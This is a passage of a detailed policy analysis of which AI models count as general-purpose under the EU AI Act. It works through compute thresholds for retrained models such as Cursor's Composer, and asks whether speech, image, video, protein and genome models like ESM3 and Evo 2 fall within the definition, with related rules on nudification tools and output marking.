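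Specialisation of this kind doesn't necessarily remove generality. The European Commission wrote, in questions and answers published before the Guidelines, that a model can still show significant generality after being fine-tuned for "a number of tasks in a specific domain". But retraining can also erase some of what a model learned earlier. Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, but these programming tests don't show how much of Kimi's knowledge of history or medicine it kept. Cursor would have to show a severe loss to rely on the exception clause. Even then, the argument that programming is itself a wide range of tasks would count against it.

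If Composer 2 is general-purpose, either Moonshot or Cursor could be responsible for it under Chapter V.

### When the company that retrains becomes the provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission says in section 3.2 of the Guidelines that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

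The threshold is relative because processing the same data takes more compute on a larger model. The original training took 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If the modifier updates all the parameters, retraining on D′ new tokens takes 6 × P × D′ operations. P cancels out when the two are compared, so the modifier exceeds the threshold when D′ is more than a third of D, regardless of the model's size.

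For example, a company might retrain an 8-billion-parameter model for hospitals. The original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold for the modifier is a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Retraining on 10 billion tokens of medical text would take 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-hundredth of the threshold. The company would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, and that much medical text may not exist.

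If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed number:

| Original model | Threshold for the modifier (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Compute known | One third of the original compute |
| Compute unknown, with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Compute unknown, without systemic risk | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |

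The fallback is usually stricter. For the hospital company, it would lower the threshold from 5 trillion tokens to about 0.7 trillion. Modifiers therefore have a reason to find out how much compute was used to train the original model, and they can often estimate it from published figures. In this passage the Commission also calls 10^23 FLOP the threshold at which a model is "presumed" to be general-purpose. It dropped that word elsewhere in the test after its consultation.

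A modifier that crosses the threshold has lighter duties than a company that builds a model from scratch, because its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the original provider and the modifier may both have duties. If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties.

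The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold of a third of the original model's compute, and its FAQ refers to "exceptional circumstances". According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor therefore used about three times the original compute, or nine times the threshold. For the next version, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts the company's share of total compute at 85 per cent, which works out at 17 times the threshold.

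It is not clear what Cursor includes in these figures. Reinforcement learning involves generating many attempts at each problem, and the compute used to generate them may not count for a model below the systemic-risk tier. But Composer 2 would exceed the threshold even if only an eighth of Cursor's share counted. Cursor is very probably the provider. The Act treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and sells that system, so it makes no difference that Cursor offers Composer inside its own product.

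The same figures suggest that Composer may be in the systemic-risk tier. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, gives 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, the model from which Moonshot developed K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters, that comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Cumulative compute includes the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer starts from. If the base accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's total and 15 per cent of Composer 2.5's, the totals were about 1.2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, both above the 10^25 threshold.

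This estimate is rough because the token count comes from a secondary source and Cursor may have measured compute in chip-hours or money instead of operations. However, K2.5 had more training than K2, which would raise both totals. Composer 2.5 would also still be above the threshold if the true figure for the base were 40 per cent lower. Cursor could argue in a notification that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. Cursor has been part of SpaceX since August, so any such duties now fall within a group that also develops the Grok models (Cursor, 2026).

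So a company can move a model into the stricter tier by specialising it in one field. This matters especially for code, because providers in that tier must assess risks that include cyber offence.

### Language models for medicine, chemistry and cell biology

Other developers have retrained language models for the sciences. Google built TxGemma, a family of models for drug development, on its general Gemma 2 models. C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale, also starts from Gemma 2 and represents a cell's gene activity as a "sentence" of gene names, so that a language model can process it. Microsoft's NatureLM handles ordinary text as well as molecules, materials, proteins, DNA and RNA.

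These models can generate language, so the modality step doesn't exclude them, though it may exclude a model that only outputs protein sequences. Most also inherit enough compute from their base model to meet the threshold. The largest Gemma 2 model has 27 billion parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, which took about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twenty times the threshold. A drug-development model made from it therefore meets the indicative criterion even before any drug-specific training.

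Whether the exception clause applies then depends on what the retraining left intact, which can vary within one family of models, such as TxGemma. Its "predict" versions answer prompts in a set format, for instance on whether a molecule will cross the blood-brain barrier. Its "chat" versions can also hold a conversation and explain their answers. A chat version that can discuss a paper, compare two compounds and draft a summary still has much of the generality of its base, so it should count. A predict version is a less clear case, because Google trained and tested it on a wide range of tasks, 66 in total, but all of them are in drug development.

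The Guidelines may not allow the predict version to be assessed separately, though. Google made both Gemma 2 and TxGemma, and the Commission counts a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model. On this view, TxGemma is a later stage of Gemma 2, and Google's duties for Gemma 2 extend to it. The one-third rule applies only to modifiers separate from the original provider.

If a separate company had made TxGemma, the rule would not have applied to it. The threshold is a third of Gemma 2's training, or about 4.3 trillion tokens. Google trained TxGemma on roughly 7 million examples, so each would have had to account for more than 600,000 tokens, counting repeats, to reach the threshold. The company would have had no duties under Chapter V, even though its model was clearly different from the original and might well be general-purpose itself.

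This leaves a gap for hazards. Suppose a start-up retrains an ordinary open model on toxicology and makes it much better at designing poisons. The start-up has used too little compute to become a provider. The original developer is responsible for the original model but has no duty to assess hazards, because that model is below the systemic-risk tier. If the original model is in that tier, its provider must assess risks, and the Guidelines suggest that this should include risks from small modifications. The Commission shifts the duty to the modifier above the one-third compute threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee such large changes, which implies that it can foresee smaller ones. But many companies may retrain a popular model for many different purposes, so this is a lot to expect of the original provider.

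### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

The Commission bases the one-third figure on an "expectation" that this much compute will produce a significant change, and it cites no experiments. Some of the experts it had commissioned proposed measuring the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sets out two ways to do this.

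Their preferred method compares ability scores. An evaluator tests the original and the modified model on the same four abilities that Burden and colleagues use to measure generality, then adds up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C is the original model's score in each ability, and C′ is the modified model's. If retraining raises logical reasoning from 4.0 to 4.5, lowers comprehension from 4.0 to 3.7 and leaves the other two unchanged, the distance is 0.8. Gains and losses both add to the distance, so a large loss of ability makes a model as "new" as an equally large gain.

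The other method compares individual answers. Two models can have the same score and still get different questions wrong. The evaluator gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and calculates:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If the two models agree 90 per cent of the time and expected agreement is 60 per cent, κ is 0.75. A κ of 1 means the two models always make the same choices, and a low κ means the modification has changed the model's behaviour.

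Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability scores because generality defines a general-purpose model, and because the scores depend less on which questions the evaluator picks. But they acknowledge that this method will not treat a model as new if it has only become better at a few specific tasks. For example, retraining a general model for chemistry may greatly improve its knowledge of toxic compounds while hardly changing its reasoning and comprehension. Comparing answers on a chemistry test would reveal the difference, so comparing answers is the better method for hazards, provided the regulator knows which field to test.

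Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that testing every modified model would be a burden, and they discuss compute, cost, and the amount and variety of data as possible shortcuts. But they want any shortcut checked first to see whether it predicts changes in behaviour. They propose modifying several models by varying amounts, measuring how much each model's behaviour changes, and setting a threshold only if the relationship is reliable. A single threshold may not work for every method. Some fine-tuning techniques update only a small set of added parameters and use far less compute than full retraining. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, and a developer can change a model's behaviour without any training by storing its parameters at lower precision.

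The study treats the threshold as a policy choice and sets none for either method, so it could not replace the one-third rule as it stands. The rule suits small companies because they can check it on paper before spending any money. Its weakness is that it has no equivalent of the exception clause. For modifiers, the Guidelines refer to a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk but do not say that such a change can override the compute test. The Commission's FAQ presents one third as the point at which a modifier becomes a provider. A modifier that uses little compute but makes a model far more dangerous could cite that wording to argue that it is not a provider.

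## Do speech, music, image and video models count?

Six of the ten examples in the European Commission's July 2025 Guidelines are models for speech, other sound or images, and all six fall outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model. But large models that generate images or video from text usually meet the definition.

### The Commission's six examples

In each example, a developer uses 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, to train a model for one purpose:

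- transcribing speech;
- generating speech from text;
- increasing the resolution of images;
- filling in damaged or missing parts of images;
- generating music from text prompts and lyrics;
- generating sound effects.

The European Commission considers that all six meet the indicative criterion. The transcription model generates text, for example, and the music model generates speech because it sings the lyrics. The exception clause then excludes any of them that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks.

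The two speech examples show that a model can produce fluent language without counting as general-purpose. A transcription model only writes down words a speaker chose, and a speech synthesiser only reads out words a user typed. A workable test for speech models is therefore whether they compose language or just convert it from one form to another, though the Commission doesn't put it this way.

The sound-effects example gives a rare hint about what "competently" means. The model can produce speech, but the speech doesn't stay consistent over a brief conversation. The Commission calls this low quality and treats sound effects as the only thing the model may do well, so producing poor speech does not make a model general-purpose.

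The image examples don't quite fit the Commission's own criterion, which requires "text-to-image" generation. The Commission counts an upscaler as meeting the criterion because it "can generate images", even though it starts from an image and needs no text. An upscaler is too narrow to be a general-purpose model either way. But the wording could matter for a model that turns photographs into videos without a text prompt, because it would meet the criterion under one wording and not the other.

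### Speech models: Whisper and Voxtral

OpenAI's Whisper transcribes speech in about 100 languages, and it can also translate speech into English and identify the language. The largest version has 1.55 billion parameters. For the large-v3 release, OpenAI trained it for two passes over about 5 million hours of audio, which Whisper processes in 30-second segments. That makes 1.2 billion segments, each with at most 1,500 audio positions and 448 text tokens. If every parameter processed every position, the total would be:

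C ≈ 6 × 1.55 × 10^9 × 1,948 × 1.2 × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP

This estimate is generous, because half of the model handles the audio and the other half the text, but it is still less than a quarter of the threshold. Whisper could therefore count only if it were exceptionally general for its compute. It is almost certainly not a general-purpose model, because all its tasks amount to reporting what someone said in a recording. A successor that exceeded 10^23 FLOP would probably not count either, though this is slightly less certain because the Commission's example covers a model that only transcribes, and translation is arguably a second task.

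Voxtral, from the French company Mistral, also takes in speech, but Mistral built it on a language model. *Voxtral* (2025) reports tests of speech translation, question answering about recordings, and standard text-comprehension exercises that the developers converted to speech. The larger version, Voxtral Small, did better than OpenAI's GPT-4o mini Audio on three of seven speech-understanding tests. Whisper could not do most of these tests because they require answers that nobody speaks in the recording.

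Voxtral Small's language model has 24 billion parameters, so under the Commission's formula it would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 0.7 trillion tokens. Developers normally train language models of that size on several trillion tokens. Voxtral Small is therefore very likely a general-purpose model. The deciding fact is that it can compose its own answers, even if a customer uses it only for transcription.

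It is less certain whether the smaller Voxtral Mini reaches the threshold. Mistral built it on a language model with about 3 billion parameters, which would need around 5.6 trillion training tokens to do so, and Mistral has not said how many it used.

### Why image generators count and music generators don't

The Commission did not add video until the final Guidelines, as Orrick's comparison shows. The Commission includes image and video models because their visual output is varied, although it considers language broader than any other modality.

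One possible defence is that the text prompt makes these models general. A user can ask the same model for a floor plan, a product photograph, a children's illustration or a picture that nobody has made before. This would explain why the criterion requires text input.

The music example undermines that defence. A music model also works from text and can produce a lullaby, a film score or an advertising jingle, yet the Commission describes all of this as a narrow set of tasks. Recital 99 makes the distinction harder to justify, since it lists audio alongside images and video. Oddly, the music model meets the indicative criterion only because of the lyrics, so a purely instrumental generator would not meet it.

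Pictures may serve more varied purposes than music. People use diagrams to explain things, maps to find their way and mock-ups to sell products, but they mostly just listen to music. That would be a reasonable basis for treating image and music models differently, but the Commission doesn't offer it. Image generators clearly count as general-purpose under the Commission's reading of the Act, but it is less certain that they count under the Act itself, because a court could decide that making pictures on request is a single task. It could also decide that making music is many tasks.

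The distinction matters to musicians because, if music generators are not general-purpose, the AI Act doesn't require their providers to have a copyright policy or publish a summary of the content used to train their models. Ordinary copyright law still applies to those providers.

### Image generators and editors

Z-Image is an open text-to-image model with 6 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in November 2025. Its developers report that the full training took 314,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 has the same peak speed for this purpose as the H100, so the hardware-based method gives:

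C = 314,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 5.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Z-Image generates images from text and its training compute clearly exceeds 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission would almost certainly treat it as general-purpose. The total would fall below that threshold only if the training chips had run at less than 9 per cent of their peak speed.

The first version of Stable Diffusion, an older image model, falls just below the threshold. Stability AI's model card lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 chips. Under the assumptions in the Commission's own image-generator example, that is about 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP. With the 30 per cent error margin, the model could fall on either side of the threshold. Stable Diffusion has long been a common base for tools that make sexual images of real people, so an image model can cause this kind of harm without much compute.

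Alibaba also trained an editing version, Z-Image-Edit, which changes an existing picture according to written instructions. It resembles the Commission's example of a model that fills in missing parts of images, but it very probably counts as general-purpose because it accepts open-ended requests, such as changing the season in a photograph, replacing a product or redrawing a portrait in another style. Alibaba also developed it from its own image generator, so the Commission would probably treat the two as one model. An editor from an unrelated company that could only remove backgrounds would not count.

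### Video and interactive worlds

The same reasoning applies to text-to-video generators as to image generators, though video generators usually need more compute. Interactive "world models" are harder to classify. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, presented in August 2025, generates a landscape from a text prompt and lets the user move through it for a few minutes, producing each frame in response to the user's movements.

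Genie 3 probably counts as a text-to-video model, because a written description determines what appears on the screen. Google DeepMind did not publish how much compute it used for training, but a model of this kind is unlikely to need less compute than Z-Image. The main reason for doubt is that two of the Commission's other examples exclude models that only play video games or only model physical systems. Genie 3 does something similar to both, but for any world a user can describe.

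The result would be different for a model that takes no text prompt. Oasis, a 2024 model from Decart, imitates the video game Minecraft by generating new frames in response to key presses. It fails the modality test because it takes no text prompt, and it is also narrow because it produces only one kind of world.

### What an image model's provider has to do

An image model that counts as general-purpose normally belongs to the lower of the Act's two tiers, so its provider only has to meet documentation and copyright requirements. The rules for this tier don't require anyone to check whether the model will edit a photograph to make a person appear nude or forge an identity document.

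The stricter tier would require an assessment of systemic risks, but Z-Image would need about 18 times its estimated compute to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which a model is presumed to belong in that tier. The Commission could still place an image model there, but an image generator would be unlikely to match the most advanced general-purpose models at anything except producing images.

When a company builds an image app on its own model, the model's classification can still decide whether the AI Office or a national authority supervises the app. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus", also makes the Commission the supervisor of AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines.

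### The ban on nudification tools

The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual material without consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has explicitly consented. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

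A provider breaks the ban by putting an AI system on the market whose purpose is to generate this material, such as a nudification app. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if it lacks adequate safeguards and produces the material in a foreseeable and repeatable way without significant technical modification. An ordinary image generator can therefore fall under the ban if its provider leaves out the safeguards. The European Union's examples of safeguards include removing explicit material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse.

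This is close to a duty to test image systems for one particular harm, since a provider can hardly show that its safeguards work without trying to defeat them. Testing a system for child sexual abuse material can itself involve generating it, so a recital treats legitimate adversarial testing as a possible defence where national law allows it.

The ban applies to narrow and general systems alike, so a nudification app can't escape by being specialised. Its limits lie elsewhere:

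- **Models without a system.** The ban covers AI *systems*, so it is unclear whether it reaches a developer who publishes only a model's weights. A recital mentions open-source releases when it discusses what corrective measures are reasonable, which suggests that openness alone is no excuse. But a bare set of weights may not be a system at all.
- **Later modification.** A developer who releases a model with good safeguards is probably not responsible if someone else retrains it on explicit images, since that could be a "significant technical modification". The person who retrains it is responsible if they then offer a system for that purpose.
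- **Private users.** The ban on use applies to "deployers", and the Act's definition of that word leaves out people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate is a matter for criminal law. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the sharing of such images, but they have until June 2027 to implement it.

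The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, points out that for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is *lower*. A nudification app with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000. An order to leave the market may be a greater threat to such a business.

### Marking, labels and fraud

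Article 50 of the Act deals with deception more broadly. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable way and provide a means of detection. This duty began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market.

The duty depends on the content and not on the generality of the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that it can apply to systems with a narrow purpose. They exempt standard editing and changes that leave the meaning intact. The results differ considerably from those under Chapter V:

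| Kind of model | General-purpose? | Must a system built on it mark the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | No | No |
| Speech synthesis | No | Yes, with an exception for some disability aids |
| Image upscaling | No | Usually not |
| Filling in images | No | If the change alters the meaning |
| Music generation | No | Yes |
| Text-to-image | Yes, above the threshold | Yes |
| Image editing from open-ended instructions | Very probably | If the change alters the meaning |
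| Interactive world from a text prompt | Probably | Yes, with a possible exemption for live output that nobody records |

Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly or audibly. The European Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly, so a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist can qualify. But the duty again excludes private individuals, even those who post deepfakes on social media. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from such content, for example by labelling it prominently, whichever tool made it. Data protection law and national rights over a person's image or voice may also apply.

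These rules offer little protection against fraud. Someone who makes a living from scam calls counts as a professional user and must label a cloned voice, but will not do so. The provider's hidden mark is more useful, because a bank or platform could check a recording for it. But the person who answers the phone is unlikely to run a detector during the call, and the mark may not survive a poor phone connection. The Act requires robust marking only as far as technically feasible.

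Open voice-cloning models are the least regulated of these models. Under the European Commission's speech-synthesis example, a model that only clones voices is not general-purpose. The nudification ban is relevant only if a system built on the model produces sexual audio. The Commission says that developers of open-source models that are not systems in themselves have no marking duty, though it encourages them to build marking in. Classifying a voice-cloning model as general-purpose would require its developer to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but neither would make scam calls harder to place.

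## Do protein and genome models count?

As the European Commission interprets the AI Act, protein and genome models are probably not general-purpose, because they don't generate human language, images or video. Their status is more debatable under the Act itself, because the largest of them took well over 10^23 FLOP to train and can do many different tasks within biology.

Most of the legal debate concerns ESM3, a protein model. The same question applies to Evo 2, a DNA model, and the case for counting it as general-purpose is in some ways stronger. Both come in several sizes, and whether a version counts can depend on its size.

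### How a biological sequence model works

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Living things build almost all their proteins from the same 20 kinds, and biologists write each kind as a letter, so a typical protein becomes a string of a few hundred letters. Biologists write DNA the same way, with four letters, one for each kind of nucleotide. A developer can train a model on these strings much as it would on text, usually treating each letter as one token.

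In masked training, the developer hides some letters and the model learns to fill them in from the others. In next-token training, the model learns to predict each letter from the ones before it, which is also how developers train most chatbot models. Neither method needs human labels, so both fit the Act's phrase "self-supervision at scale".

To fill in letters well, a model has to learn patterns that evolution has left in the data. For example, two amino acids that touch when a protein folds often change together as the protein evolves. A model that uses one to predict the other has learnt something about the protein's shape, even if it was trained only on letters.

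One trained model can serve several purposes. A biologist can use it to complete a partial sequence or write a new one. They can also compare the probabilities it gives to the normal and mutated versions of a sequence, since a large drop suggests that the mutation is harmful. They can also feed the model's internal representation of a sequence into a small second model that predicts, for example, which parts of a gene code for protein.

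### ESM3

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, which was trained on the sequence, three-dimensional structure and function of proteins. Hayes and colleagues turned structure into tokens too, using an alphabet of 4,096 symbols for the local shape around each amino acid. For function, they used about 68,000 keywords from written descriptions in biological databases.

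Hayes and colleagues used masked training, hiding 30 per cent of the sequence on average because an early version that hid a fixed 15 per cent was poor at generating proteins. They also left out whole kinds of information at random so that the model would learn to predict any kind from any other.

A user can supply whatever is known about a protein and have ESM3 predict the rest. The model can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, or propose a sequence that would fold into a given structure. It can also label the parts of a protein by function, or design a whole protein around a few atoms in fixed positions.

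The best-known result is a new green fluorescent protein, a glowing protein that biologists use to see inside cells. Biohub's *ESM3* describes how the developers prompted the model with the structure of a few amino acids from the core of a natural version. They tested 96 designs in the laboratory, chose a dim one unlike any known protein, and had ESM3 generate another 96 from it. The brightest glowed about as strongly as natural versions, although only 58 per cent of its sequence matched that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

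### Evo 2

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed Evo 2 with the chip company Nvidia and several universities. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report training it by next-token prediction on genomes from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms. It can process up to a million nucleotides at once.

DNA contains the instructions for making RNA and proteins, so a DNA model can also be useful for studying them. Without further training, Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect proteins and RNA, which human gene variants cause disease, and which genes a bacterium needs to survive. It also generated 250 versions of the human mitochondrial genome, and sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome and a yeast chromosome. In the bacterial sequences, nearly 70 per cent of the genes resembled known protein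 families. This suggests the sequences are realistic, but it doesn't show that such a genome would keep a cell alive.

Laboratory tests have since confirmed some of Evo 2's designs. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, describes designs for a virus that infects only bacteria. After researchers trained the model further on similar viruses, 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked.

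Brixi and colleagues describe their approach as "emphasizing generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization" and stress that a single model performs all the tasks in their paper. A provider arguing that Evo 2 is narrow would have to explain those statements.

### Which versions exceed 10^23 FLOP?

Hayes and colleagues give the compute for each ESM3 model, and Brixi and colleagues give it for the largest Evo 2 model. The table's figures for the two smaller Evo 2 models come from the Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × tokens.

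| Version | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Against 10^23 | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3 open | 1.4 billion | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | Below | Yes |
| ESM3 medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10^22 | Below | No |
| ESM3 large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Above | No |
| Evo 2 1B | 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10^21 | Below | Yes |
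| Evo 2 7B | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | Almost on the line | Yes |
| Evo 2 40B | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Above | Yes |

The figures for ESM3 differ from those in a detailed legal analysis of the model. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, write that even the smallest version took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. Their own numbers don't support this:

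C ≈ 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 771 × 10^9 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The developers' preprint, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2024), shows that the larger figure belongs to the model with 98 billion parameters. The figure of 771 billion tokens is also for that model's data, and it counts each distinct token once. Including repeats, the large model trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens and the open one on far fewer.

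The correction matters because Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version, which anyone can download and run. Its developers trained it with about one thirty-seventh of the compute set by the 10^23 threshold. It therefore fails the compute half of the indicative criterion, even if the Commission were to accept protein sequences as language. Each size of ESM3 had its own training run, so the large model's compute doesn't count towards the small one's. Hayes and colleagues did use another model to generate extra training sequences, but the Commission doesn't count compute for that kind of work towards the threshold.

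Evo 2 is different because its largest version, Evo 2 40B, is both free to download and more than 22 times the threshold. It would meet the criterion if DNA counted as language.

Evo 2 7B is too close to the 10^23 FLOP threshold to classify with the formula. The formula gives 9.4 × 10^22 FLOP for the model's actual 6.5 billion parameters and 1.01 × 10^23 for the 7 billion in its name, and the Commission's 30 per cent error margin covers both. The formula is also for standard transformers, and Evo 2 has a different design. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a very long sequence, and the last stages of Evo 2's training used sequences of up to a million nucleotides. About 7 per cent more operations than the lower estimate would put the model over the threshold, so its developers would need to count the operations properly.

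A newer version has 20 billion parameters. According to the model's code repository, *Evo 2*, it performs as well as the 40-billion version at twice the speed. If it was trained from scratch, it would have exceeded the threshold after about 830 billion tokens, roughly a third of what the 7-billion version received.

### Are proteins and DNA a "language"?

The Commission could bring the largest biological models into scope without changing its criterion, according to Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*. Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, argues as follows:

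1. A model meets the criterion if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language.
2. The large version of ESM3 took about ten times that much compute, and it generates protein sequences.
3. Protein sequences are a language, because different combinations of amino acids have different meanings, much as words and sentences do in English.
4. The large version of ESM3 therefore meets the criterion.

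The third step is the disputed one. In its favour, the Commission wrote "language" in the criterion, not "human language". Its examples include "natural language", but Hopkins points out that they are not exhaustive. The Commission also counts computer code as text, so it can't have meant only the languages that people speak. Developers use the word too. Brixi and colleagues call Evo 2 a language model, and Biohub calls ESM3 "a frontier language model for the life sciences".

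The developers' choice of words is weak evidence, though. They use the term because they borrowed their training methods from language models, and a court would be unlikely to base a law's scope on a technical label. Code is also a poor comparison, because people invented programming languages to express their intentions and can read what others write in them.

A stronger objection comes from the European Commission's reasons for giving priority to language, which are that a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Qureshi and colleagues think these reasons apply only to human language, but Hopkins thinks ESM3 does all three in the language of proteins.

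She is right about storing knowledge, since ESM3 could not predict structures without having learnt a lot about proteins. ESM3 also does something like reasoning. The medium-sized model produced more reliable designs when it worked in stages, first choosing the general pattern of folds, then the full shape and finally the sequence. Hayes and colleagues call this "chain of thought", the usual term for a chatbot writing out its steps.

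The comparison with human language fails for communication. A person can describe a new task in English and then ask about the answer, but can't use amino acids to ask ESM3 why it prefers one design to another. Users can combine ESM3's inputs in a great many ways, but the developers fixed the kinds of input in advance.

This objection is slightly weaker for Evo 2. According to the Arc Institute, Breslow and colleagues found that Evo 2 can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, and that it did this better than Qwen3 language models of similar size. A user can therefore set it new tasks without retraining, but only tasks that can be expressed as patterns in a string of letters.

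The Commission's chess example also counts against a broad reading of "language". The Commission describes a chess model as one that may be unable to generate text, even though such a model could easily output moves in standard chess notation. The Commission evidently doesn't regard every meaningful string of symbols as text.

Both sides overlook that ESM3 can take function keywords as input and predict them as output. Qureshi and colleagues' statement that it never receives human language as input is therefore not quite true. A small additional model turns ESM3's keyword predictions back into words, so on a very literal reading, the large version generates text. But it only attaches labels from a fixed list. If that counted as generating language, so would an image classifier's outputting the word "cat".

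Hopkins's reading is possible, but it doesn't fit the purpose of the criterion. Even if a protein or genome model counted as generating language, and so was in scope by default, its provider could still use the exception clause to argue that biology is too narrow a field.

### Is breadth within biology enough?

Hopkins also uses the exception clause in the opposite direction, to include a model that doesn't meet the criterion. She argues that a model can be general enough within biology alone. The clause overrides both the compute threshold and the language requirement, so this is the only way the open version of ESM3 could count.

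This works only if the tasks are distinct. Qureshi and colleagues list five for ESM3: generating new sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence for a given structure, annotating function, and improving a design over several rounds. The model does all five by filling in blanks, but a chatbot model does everything by predicting the next token, and nobody concludes that it has only one task. It makes more sense to distinguish tasks by the problem the user wants to solve. Predicting whether a gene variant causes cancer and designing an enzyme to break down plastic are different problems by that standard.

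The model also has to perform the tasks competently, which again depends on its size. On a standard test of structure prediction, where a perfect score is 1, the open version of ESM3 scored 0.80 and the large version 0.88. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's specialist model for this task, scored 0.90. The gap between the ESM3 versions was much wider when they had to design proteins around atoms in specified positions. After extra training for this task, the smallest size of ESM3 solved 19 per cent of the problems within 128 attempts, and the large version solved 66 per cent. RFdiffusion, a specialist design tool, solved 48 per cent. The large version is clearly competent at several tasks, while the open one is decent at some and poor at the hardest.

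Some other evidence shows that people can build ESM models into many applications, which is a separate part of the definition. It doesn't show how many tasks ESM3 can perform as released. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* presents the ESM family as a foundation for many applications. Biohub's examples include improving antibodies and spotting dangerous Covid variants early, but they involve ESM3's predecessors, and some of the teams retrained the model first.

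Hopkins also argues that narrow biological models should count if people can combine them. For example, one model might design a viral genome and another might predict how harmful the virus would be. Evo 2's developers combined models in a similar way for a harmless purpose. They used Evo 2 to propose stretches of DNA and two other models, Enformer and Borzoi, to select those that a cell would keep open or closed in a pattern that spelled out short messages in Morse code. But Evo 2 could not have done this alone, and the definition concerns what a model can do. If being useful in combination were enough, almost any model would be general-purpose.

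The hardest part is showing that performing many biological tasks amounts to "significant generality". The definition doesn't require a model to work across several fields, and recital 98 doesn't limit the kind of training data. Even the open version of ESM3 has more than the recital's one billion parameters. But its 320 billion training tokens are few by the Commission's standards, since small language models that exceed the Commission's threshold were typically trained on 10 trillion or more. Evo 2 40B's 9.3 trillion tokens are much harder to dismiss.

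The Commission accepts image generators as general-purpose because their output is flexible, and that reasoning also supports counting models that design proteins. Proteins can be medicines, industrial enzymes or laboratory tools, so a model that designs them on request seems flexible in much the same way.

Qureshi and colleagues raise three objections from the legal texts:

- **The list in recital 99.** Its examples are text, audio, images and video, which suggests that lawmakers had models involving human language in mind. The list is open, but a court might not stretch it as far as proteins.
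- **The example of physical systems.** The Commission says that a model for "modelling weather patterns or physical systems" is out of scope, and a folding protein is a physical system. But it excludes such a model only if it has a narrow set of tasks. ESM3 also annotates function and designs new proteins, so the example doesn't clearly apply to it.
- **The example of song lyrics.** A music model is out of scope even though it can sing words. Qureshi and colleagues infer that a model without any human language "plainly cannot" qualify. This doesn't follow, because the Commission excludes the music model for being narrow, and the exception clause exists partly for models that lack the usual kinds of output.

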